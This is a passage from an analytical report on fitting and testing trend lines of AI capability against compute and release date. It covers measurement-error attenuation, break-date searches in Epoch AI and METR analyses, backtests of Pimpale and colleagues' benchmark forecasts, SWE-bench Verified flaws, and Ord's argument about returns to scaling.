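where V is the variance of the true log10(C) and v is the variance of the errors. Statisticians call this attenuation.

Suppose a typical error is a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, so that v is 0.09. For models spaced evenly over three orders of magnitude, V is 0.96, and a true slope of 100 shrinks to about 91. Over one order of magnitude, V is 0.11, and the same slope shrinks to about 54. The formula is for large samples, and with only eight models the slope shrinks slightly less on average.

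Attenuation can make two equal slopes look different. If one group spans three orders of magnitude of compute and the other spans one, two identical slopes of 100 will look like 91 and 54. The same can happen when one group contains open models with published training details and the other contains proprietary models whose compute is only roughly estimated. Dividing each slope by its shrinkage factor corrects the bias if the size of the errors is known, but it increases the standard error by the same proportion.

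### Where the textbook formula fails

The standard errors above assume that each model is an independent draw from around its line. Frontier models aren't, because they are selected for unusually high ratings. With a scatter of 40 points, the best of two equally good models is on average 23 points above the line, and the best of ten is 62 above. If developers release ten small models for every two large ones, selection raises the low-compute end of the frontier 39 points more than the high-compute end. Over three orders of magnitude, that flattens the slope by 13 points per tenfold increase in compute.

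Frontier points also always rise, because each is chosen for scoring higher than the one before. This hides the scatter and makes the formula's standard error too small. One way to correct for this is to simulate many sets of models scattered around a single straight line, pick the frontier from each in the usual way, and count how often the trend lines of two groups differ by as much as the real ones do.

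Ratings from a shared pool have correlated errors, because a lucky run of votes for one model shifts the ratings of every model that faced it. The bootstrap accounts for these correlations when estimating the uncertainty in a trend line's slope, by repeatedly redrawing the votes at random and refitting every rating and the slope.

Models from one family are built in similar ways, so eight of them provide less information than eight unrelated models would. The five family slopes calculated earlier from Pimpale and colleagues' Arena data range from 41 to 121, with a standard deviation of about 32 points. A slope can therefore be estimated precisely for one family and still predict another family's slope poorly. To compare two kinds of model, such as open and proprietary, the analyst should treat each family's slope as one observation.

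A single model can also strongly affect the result. In the worked example over three orders of magnitude, raising the rating of a model at the end of the line by 40 points changes the slope by 8, while raising one near the middle by the same amount changes it by 1. Over one order of magnitude, the same increase for a model at the end changes the slope by 23. The simplest check is to drop each model in turn and refit the line.

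Epoch AI similarly checked its trend for the largest training runs from 2010 to 2024 by fitting it with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| Fit to frontier models | Growth per year with the two programs | Growth per year without them |
|---|---|---|
| One line for the whole period | 5.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Two lines that meet, recent part | 3.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Two lines with a jump between them, recent part | 4.4-fold | 4.8-fold |

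The two Go programs sit near the middle of the period, so they make no visible difference to a single straight line. They do affect a line that is allowed to bend, because they fall at the end of one segment and the start of the other. Epoch AI compared the fits by BIC, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. Allowing a bend lowered the score by 38 points with the Go programs and by 21 without them, which is still strong evidence of a slowdown. The size of the slowdown is much less certain, because the estimated recent growth rate changes when the two programs are removed, and by about as much when the line is allowed to jump.

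### Breaks found by searching

The standard test for a change of trend at a known date comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. Fit one line to all n points and call the sum of squared errors RSS_1. Then fit separate lines before and after the date and call their combined sum RSS_2. The test statistic is

F = ((RSS_1 - RSS_2)/2)/(RSS_2/(n - 4))

A large value means that the second line reduces the errors by more than chance would.

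The test assumes that someone chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the best one will find a large F even in data with no break. If only one coefficient can change, the 5% threshold for F in a large sample is 3.8 for a fixed date, but almost 9 for the best date in the middle 70% of the sample.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* searches for the break date by trying 5,000 candidates, each time fitting two lines that meet at the break. The analysis covers models released from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 index points a year before it and 15.5 after.

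The break improved the BIC by 3.4 points, a much smaller margin than in the compute data. The published scores imply that it reduced the squared error by about 40%, which corresponds to an F of about 10. That would have easily passed the threshold of 4.6 if Epoch AI had chosen April 2024 in advance. When the date is found by searching the data, the threshold is about 9 in large samples and higher in small ones. The tables that give these higher thresholds aren't designed for 17 record-setting models, so they are only a rough guide, but they make the result look much closer to borderline.

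Epoch AI also ran a bootstrap, in which the two-line fit had the better BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the break date could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. These results support an acceleration, but its size and timing are uncertain. The analysis didn't test a smooth curve, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cautions that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint suggests.

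### Was it a bend or a jump?

The follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), addressed several of these weaknesses. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and judged them by how well they predicted later models rather than how well they fit past ones. It fitted each curve to the models up to a certain date and tested its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated the test. A curve with an extra bend that only fits noise should predict badly.

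Three of the four measures showed an acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smooth accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

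Frequent releases can make progress look faster, because each one is another chance to raise the record. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with values interpolated for every day, and with only the main numbered releases of three companies, and its conclusions held. However, the three measures aren't independent, since all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easy.

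The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the data best. This could mean that reasoning models did not speed up progress on such tasks, but the data include only about a year of models from before the change, and Epoch AI points out that a test with so little data would probably miss a real break.

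In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the comparison with 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 other models. The index rose by 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others. Applying the regression above to the published scores, with time in place of compute, gives a difference of 7.8 points a year, with a 95% interval from 5.2 to 10.4. The interval excludes zero, so the two trends clearly differ by the textbook standard.

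GPT-4 alone accounts for more than half of the difference in slope between the reasoning and non-reasoning models. It came out in March 2023, and no other model in the data beat it until Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. The other nine non-reasoning models improved by 10.8 points a year, compared with 6.4 when GPT-4 is included. Leaving it out reduces the difference to 3.4 points a year, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.6. That is still significant, but it means the reasoning models improved about 1.3 times as fast as the others, rather than 2.2 times.

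GPT-4 belongs in the data, and there really was little progress in the year after it. But fitting the lines without GPT-4 shows that the low earlier rate comes mostly from that year, and that non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in 2024. Leaving GPT-4 out changes the gap in level less than it changes the difference in rate. At the end of February 2025, the reasoning line was about 8 points above the non-reasoning line with GPT-4 in the fit, and about 6 points above it without GPT-4.

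A jump could also explain the puzzling break date in the first analysis, where the whole range of plausible dates falls before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The two lines of the September 2026 analysis cross in February 2024 when extended backwards. A fit that forces its two segments to meet can't represent a jump in September 2024, so it has to start the steeper line several months too early.

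### METR's three doubling times

METR's time horizon seems to show an even larger acceleration. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, each for a trend with a different starting point. The table compares them with the doubling times from the earlier set of tasks and includes 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Start of trend | Doubling time in days, old tasks | Doubling time in days, new tasks | Doublings per year, new tasks |
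|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 4.1 |

The three windows overlap, since every model in the shortest one also counts in the other two, so the last column does not by itself show a steady acceleration. A proper test would compare the models before a given date with those after it. The shortest window also has no interval, and METR re-estimated only 14 models for the new version.

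The start date matters partly because horizons on the new tasks barely rose in 2023. The original GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on these tasks, and the version from November 2023 has one of 3.6. A trend that starts in 2023 includes this flat stretch, while one that starts in 2024 begins just after it and rises immediately. On the old tasks, horizons did rise between the same two models, from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes.

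Changing the tasks steepened the line. The new set lowered the estimates for the two GPT-4 models by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Nearly all of these changes are within the individual models' margins of error, but together they lowered the early end of the line and raised the late end, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

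The evidence for a break in the trend has grown. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate since 2019. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's early suggestion of faster growth from 2024 rested on only six models. Later models have mostly followed the faster trend, which a lucky choice of start date wouldn't explain.

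How long the faster trend has lasted depends on the success rate used to measure it. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly until OpenAI's o3 and then returned to roughly its earlier slope. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was slightly above the trend at 50% and on or slightly below it at 80%.

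That model's 50% horizon is about 12 hours, but the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The two ends are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 11 months of progress even at the fastest of the three rates. A point this uncertain at the end of a line shouldn't decide whether the line has bent. The problem gets worse for stronger models, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

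### A second acceleration at Anthropic?

In November 2026, after examining internal data at Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). This figure is based on Anthropic's own benchmark index. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, is about twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

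Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size, but the baseline and the choice of models both affect it. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. An earlier estimate, based on public documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The end of the line will look too steep if the earlier points are dated by public release and the newest ones by when Anthropic finished the models.

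A one-time jump and a steeper slope look alike for the first few models after the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. He may be right, but outsiders can't check, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

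### Slopes read off a chart

Sometimes the only data are points on a company's chart. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% as the compute used for reinforcement learning increased a hundredfold, and from about 20% to 80% as the compute used to answer increased a hundredfold.

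Here both charts show the same model on the same test, so their vertical axes share a unit. Converting accuracy to odds, as for CoinRun and MATH, gives 119 Elo points per tenfold increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning and 241 per tenfold increase in the compute used to answer. Ord's conclusion that the first slope is half the second therefore doesn't depend on using percentages. A later chart of o1 and o3 during training supports the lower figure. Accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold, which is about 132 Elo points per tenfold increase.

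OpenAI gave no standard errors, so Ord's estimate has none either. If each end of each line could be off by three percentage points, the ratio of the slopes, 0.55 from the rounded figures, would have a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.7. The whole interval is clearly below 1, so the difference is significant, but its size is uncertain. That uncertainty matters because Ord uses the ratio to work out how much extra training would match a hundredfold increase in answering compute. He gets 10,000-fold, but a ratio of 0.7 gives about 700-fold and a ratio of 0.4 gives 100,000-fold.

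Ord's next step, comparing reinforcement learning with pre-training, is weaker. He assumes that a hundredfold increase in pre-training is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in answering compute, and therefore to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, the square of a thousand. He cites Jones's Hex experiments as one of two sources for the thousandfold figure. In those experiments, each tenfold increase in training compute could reduce the compute needed in play by a factor of about 15, which makes 225 for a hundredfold increase. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million. Nobody has shown that a rate measured in Hex also applies to language models.

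The points on the training chart also come from successive stages of one run, so, like OpenAI Five's rating curve, they can't show how much a larger run would gain. Ord also compares o1, o3 and GPT-5, which come from more than one run, but those models may differ in other ways. He also infers the tenfold increase in GPT-5's reinforcement learning from the pattern he is testing.

The slopes also depend on which compute is plotted on the horizontal axis. In Ord's illustration, the step from o1 to o3 multiplied reinforcement learning compute by ten but raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training total. If that step adds 119 Elo points, a graph of rating against total compute would have a slope of about 3,200 points per tenfold increase. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5,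 and the same 119 points give a slope of about 160. A test on such a graph would find a highly significant break even if each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning had always added the same number of Elo points.

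## How well forecasts read off these curves have done

A forecaster who uses a graph of rating against compute to predict AI abilities must estimate how much compute developers will use, read the matching rating off the line, convert that rating into a benchmark score, and judge what a system with that score could do in real work. Tests of this method have had mixed results. Lines that fit past models almost perfectly have predicted later ones poorly, and the forecasts that did best in backtests used release date instead of training compute.

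### What the chain assumes

Estimates of future compute usually assume that recent growth will continue, but even recent compute use is uncertain. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assessed the AI 2027 scenario it had published in 2025. The group estimated that probably no leading company had made a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but stressed that this was extremely uncertain. If the estimate is right, a forecast based on the size of the largest training run would have predicted almost no progress during 2025, when benchmark scores rose steeply.

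Predicting a rating from compute assumes that the line stays straight and that new models gain as much from compute as the old ones did. It also assumes a fixed rating pool. Pimpale and colleagues advise reading a predicted Arena rating as the strength of a future model relative to the models of early 2025. Arena has refitted its ratings since then, so outsiders can't easily check the predicted ratings, though they can check the benchmark scores predicted from them.

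To get from rating to score, Pimpale and colleagues use an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^-(a × rating + b))

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. This assumes that models with the same rating get about the same score, and that a perfect score is possible. It also assumes a constant set-up, meaning the tools, prompts and number of attempts that a model gets. The set-up can matter as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with Pimpale and colleagues' simple set-up, and 62% with the best public one.

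The last step assumes that a benchmark score carries over to work outside the benchmark. It has no agreed formula.

### Early tests of prediction from compute

Pimpale and colleagues summarise two 2024 studies that tried to predict scores across many language models. In one, David Owen used scaled FLOP to predict results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. He could predict the average score but not the scores on individual tasks. Quirks of individual tasks partly cancel out in an average, so a forecaster who predicts overall progress correctly can still be wrong about the ability that matters for a decision.

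Ruan and colleagues combined benchmark scores into a composite that rose in nearly straight lines within model families. They found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, and that predictions from such components were more accurate than predictions directly from compute. But a forecaster can use this approach on a new family only after testing some of its members. Extending an existing family's line doesn't require those tests, but it underestimates later models because it leaves out improvements in method between families.

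Controlled experiments avoid this difficulty because they keep the method the same. For example, Zheng and colleagues' Elo lines for video games were off by only about 80 points at a hundred times the compute.

### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of frontier models. Each starts from either scaled training compute or release date. Some predict the score directly from that input, while others first predict the Arena rating or a component that combines other benchmark scores, and then use that to predict the score.

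They sorted their 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and then to the first three to predict the fourth. They did this for six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for frontier models, where 0.10 is 10 percentage points.

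| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the benchmark component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Forecasts made from compute by way of Arena rating were by far the least accurate, typically missing by about 20 percentage points. Replacing compute with release date halved the error. The most accurate forecasts were made from release date by way of the benchmark component.

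Compute was more informative than release date, however, in a separate comparison that included all the models, not just those on the frontier. Predictions from compute had an error of 0.102, compared with 0.146 for predictions from date. Developers release large and small models in the same month, and the release date doesn't distinguish them. That disadvantage mostly disappears among frontier models, which are the best of their time.

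Once a model had an Arena rating, that rating was a good predictor, with an error of 0.080 in the same comparison. So the worst route probably did badly because of the step from compute to rating.

### Why a near-perfect line predicted badly

The line of Arena rating against compute had an R² above 0.91, which seems hard to reconcile with the largest error in the table. Pimpale and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their data suggest two causes.

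The high R² describes a line through the six models on the final compute frontier. All six came out between June and September 2024, in the last of the four groups, so nobody could have drawn that line earlier. The backtest had to predict from different lines, fitted to earlier models.

The earliest line depends heavily on one weak model, Dolly 12B, which is rated 822, while every other model in the data is rated at least 988. Dolly also used the least compute of the first group, so it sits at the left end of the compute frontier and makes the line steep, at roughly 170 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. That is about three times the slope in the full data. The line predicts a rating of about 850 for Google's Gemma 2B, which came out a few months later and was rated 990. Once Gemma 2B is in the data, it replaces Dolly on the frontier and the slope falls to about 75 points.

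Dolly would distort forecasts made by the other routes much less. Its benchmark scores are all within about 10 percentage points of those of Vicuna 7B, which is rated 1,005, so it is an outlier only in its rating. It also isn't on the frontier by date, because Vicuna has an earlier release date in the data and a higher rating. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but only rerunning the backtest without Dolly could confirm it.

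The other cause is that better methods keep raising the line. Gemma 2 2B came out about four months after the first Gemma 2B, with about the same number of parameters and a rating 150 points higher. Plotting ratings against compute gives a trend line that leaves out such improvements, while a trend line against release date includes them as long as they continue at the same pace.

With so few frontier models, the exact errors are unreliable. Some of the test periods were only two months long, and the difference between 0.082 and 0.095 could easily be chance. The backtest is also weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

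### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for three tests of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using software tools. They predicted Arena ratings from release dates, then test scores from those ratings. This method was second-best in the backtest, but they used it because almost every leading model had an Arena rating, while many lacked the other benchmark scores.

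SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. Cybench uses challenges from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and work at the level of human experts gets 1.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the end-of-2025 results in the next table. The score for the simple set-up is from February 2026 and comes from *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). The last column shows when Pimpale and colleagues' forecast would have reached the actual score, using an S-curve through their forecast for January 2026 and their date for a higher score.

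| Benchmark and set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Actual score | When the forecast reaches that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple | 54% | 76.8% | January 2027 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best | 87% | 80.9% | October 2025 |
| Cybench, simple | 55% | No comparable result | – |
| Cybench, best | 66% | 82% | July 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | Mid-2027 |

Progress was about a year ahead of the forecast on SWE-bench Verified with the simple set-up, six months ahead on Cybench and almost a year and a half ahead on RE-Bench. It was two or three months behind on SWE-bench Verified with the best set-up. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they fitted them mostly to models that predated reasoning models, and three of the four forecasts were too low.

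Two of the comparisons are inexact. Willison's figure comes from a test that gives models only a command line, while Pimpale and colleagues also provided a file editor and stopped each attempt after 50 messages. The leading model on Willison's chart, Claude Opus 4.5, ran with a high level of reasoning. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks.

Even so, Pimpale and colleagues made an error on SWE-bench Verified that isn't visible from their forecast for the best set-up alone. They expected the best set-up to beat the simple one by 33 percentage points, but the actual gap was about 4. Newer models seem to need much less help from specially designed tools and prompts, and a curve fitted to older models would not have shown this change.

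They also predicted when models would reach high scores:

- They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified with the best set-up around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. A leaderboard on the website Steel.dev gives Claude Mythos 93.9%, on a page with a date in March 2026. If that date is roughly right, the forecast was very close.
- They expected 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. According to the website AI World, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 100% when it could make up to 30 attempts, and Mythos did so on the first attempt. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so models passed 90% either at the early end of the interval or just before it.
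- They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, and models passed it about a year early. This was still inside the interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and was too wide to be much use.

### Did the curve do better than people?

Epoch AI's article analyses a survey by the group AI Digest covering the same three benchmarks and two others. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress.

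| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's median is almost the same as Pimpale and colleagues' forecast on SWE-bench Verified, slightly worse on Cybench, and much better on RE-Bench. Respondents could consider news that the curve left out, such as OpenAI's o3, which raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey.

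The AI 2027 scenario used more detailed reasoning but still overestimated progress. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The AI Futures Project estimated that, across all the scenario's measurable predictions, actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. Expert forecasts, survey medians and fitted curves all overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark itself may be part of the reason.

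### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 problems that o3 often failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for fixes to bugs other than the one described.

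That is 82 flawed problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%, less than the 87% Pimpale and colleagues predicted. Their S-curve levels off at 100%, so it would be too high near the top even if they had predicted the models' abilities correctly.

It is uncertain how much faulty problems held scores down. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the share of faulty problems at only 5% to 10%. In its review of the forecasts, Epoch AI also doubts that flaws alone held scores near 80%, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch AI's own runs.

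A score above 83.6% could also come from memory. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that all three models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce parts of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. If OpenAI's count is right, a score of 93.9% means that Claude Mythos solved at least 50 of the 82 flawed problems. Some of those may have been hard rather than impossible, but predicting the score well then partly means predicting how much of the test has leaked into training data.

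OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### From test scores to real work

The people who run a project may reject a change that passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

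Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score (standard error 2.7). Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or failed to fix the bug. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code.

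A forecast's accuracy depends on whether this gap is growing. If the gap is constant, a line through benchmark scores gives the right rate of progress but predicts each level of usefulness too early. METR found that acceptance improved by 9.6 percentage points a year less than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. There is strong evidence that scores overstate usefulness, but only weak evidence that they overstate the rate of improvement.

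The survey's revenue forecast, by contrast, was too low. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct one, growth of two to three times a year would have led to at most about $19 billion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made similar errors. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

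### Why a few rising curves can mislead

Benchmark designers choose tasks that current models mostly fail but might soon solve. A test can't rank models if they all pass it or all score zero. Once models approach a perfect score, developers move on to a harder test. A chart of well-known benchmarks will therefore show one steep curve after another whether AI is improving quickly or slowly. The speed shows only in how long each curve takes to climb, which also depends on how designers mix easy and hard tasks.

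Raising a test score from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, or about 760 Elo points if the test counts as an opponent of fixed strength. Outside that range, large changes in ability produce small changes in score. Doubling the odds raises a score from 50% to 67%, but from 95% to only 97.4%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a case in which this confused people. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored similarly on several security benchmarks that both had nearly completed, although the released version of Mythos was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

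Developers also influence which abilities appear on the chart. Anthropic featured SWE-bench Verified prominently in its announcements, and some companies employed people to improve their scores on it. Tasks that a program can mark are easier to turn into benchmarks and training data. Work whose results are slow or disputed has fewer benchmarks and less training data, so progress on the chart may be faster than progress elsewhere.

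The choice of systems also matters. Graphs of how long a task a language model can complete include only general-purpose systems, so they leave out chess engines, even though an engine can play well for hours. That choice is reasonable, but it means that a high score in one activity is weak evidence of general ability unless the systems being compared are already alike. AlphaGo's rise above earlier Go programs, for example, gave no indication of how soon a program could write an email.

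The usual reply is that language-model benchmarks are much more closely related than Go and email. Ruan and colleagues' single component is evidence for this, and Pimpale and colleagues' backtest is stronger evidence because it involved prediction. They predicted a benchmark's scores from a component built only from the other benchmarks, with an error of 0.068, which was lower than when they used Arena rating, compute or date. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, the Epoch Capabilities Index also predicts scores on individual benchmarks well.

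This answers the claim that each curve measures only one narrow skill. It doesn't solve the selection problem, because the component can include only abilities that someone has tested. The models also resemble one another because they learned from similar text by similar methods. If developers trained heavily on a few subjects, scores in different subjects could diverge, as they already do when a small model does well on mathematics but not on science questions. The component therefore predicts scores on the next benchmark of the same kind well, but predicts performance in a job that no benchmark resembles less well.

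### Does a straight line mean poor returns?

Ord argues for a pessimistic reading in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Equal gains along the line require exponentially more compute, which computer scientists usually take as a sign that a method is little better than brute force. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord argues that in most fields, needing 70 times the resources for each noticeable improvement would count as failure.

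He makes a similar point about the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, in which a model's loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in practical methods.

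The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on which measure is used. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so reducing it from 6 to 3, as in Ord's example, raises the typical probability from about 0.25% to 5%, a factor of 20.

The same test gives very different results for the slopes in this report. Doubling Bradley-Terry strength takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, where α is the compute exponent.

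| Measure | Power of compute | Compute needed to double it |
|---|---|---|
| One divided by the loss | 0.05 | 1,000,000 times |
| Strength on Arena | 0.14 | About 150 times |
| Strength in Connect Four | 0.55 | 3.5 times |
| METR's time horizon | 0.69 | 2.7 times |
| Strength in Hex | 1.25 | 1.7 times |

By Ord's standard, returns are poor on Arena, acceptable in Connect Four and good in Hex, though all three graphs show a straight line. Whether returns are good depends on the line's slope and on what a doubling of the measure is worth, not on whether the line is straight. The figure for the time horizon makes the returns to compute look better than they are, because later models also had better methods.

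Another answer to Ord is that the inputs have grown exponentially too. He uses Epoch AI's older estimates, in which compute grew fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three a year, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. At a constant growth rate like this, performance that rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute also rises steadily over time. Ord accepts this and calls progress over time impressive. But he argues that better methods have reduced the compute needed for every level of performance without changing how many times more compute the next level takes.

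For a forecast by date, halving the compute needed to reach a given rating has the same effect as doubling the compute available, but the forecast holds only if both trends continue. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows by about 1.18 orders of magnitude a year. If compute grew only twofold and methods kept improving at the same rate, this would drop to 0.78, and yearly gains in rating would shrink by a third. They would shrink further if finding better methods also requires growing amounts of compute. The AI Futures Project expects the growth of both compute and research staff to slow.

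Small gains can also matter a lot when they cross a threshold. Suppose a company will let an AI agent work unsupervised once it succeeds 90% of the time. Going from 85% to 90% changes how the company works, even though it is a gain of only 80 Elo points against the task, while the 170-point gain from 20% to 40% may change nothing. A straight line on the graph can therefore correspond to long periods with little practical effect, followed by sudden usefulness.

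Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI system's ability by about 1.2 standard deviations, measured across the people in a profession, and lets three times as many copies run, each 1.25 times as fast. In a profession of two million people with normally distributed ability, a system that started at the median would move from rank 1,000,000 to about 230,000 after the first tenfold increase, then to 16,000, 320 and 2. Each step is the same size on the graph, but the later ones take the system past people whose skills are very rare.

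The estimate is speculative. It relies on a few comparisons, such as the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and exams have the same weakness as other benchmarks. Redwood Research also expects progress past the top human experts to be slower than the estimate implies.

Ord allows that practical effects may grow much faster than measures of quality, and that a company could rationally pay exponentially rising costs if the rewards were large enough. The revenue figures fit that possibility. Combined annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and with xAI included it was 4.8 times as high a year later. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers adopt a product, so we can't tell from it how much of the increase came from better models.
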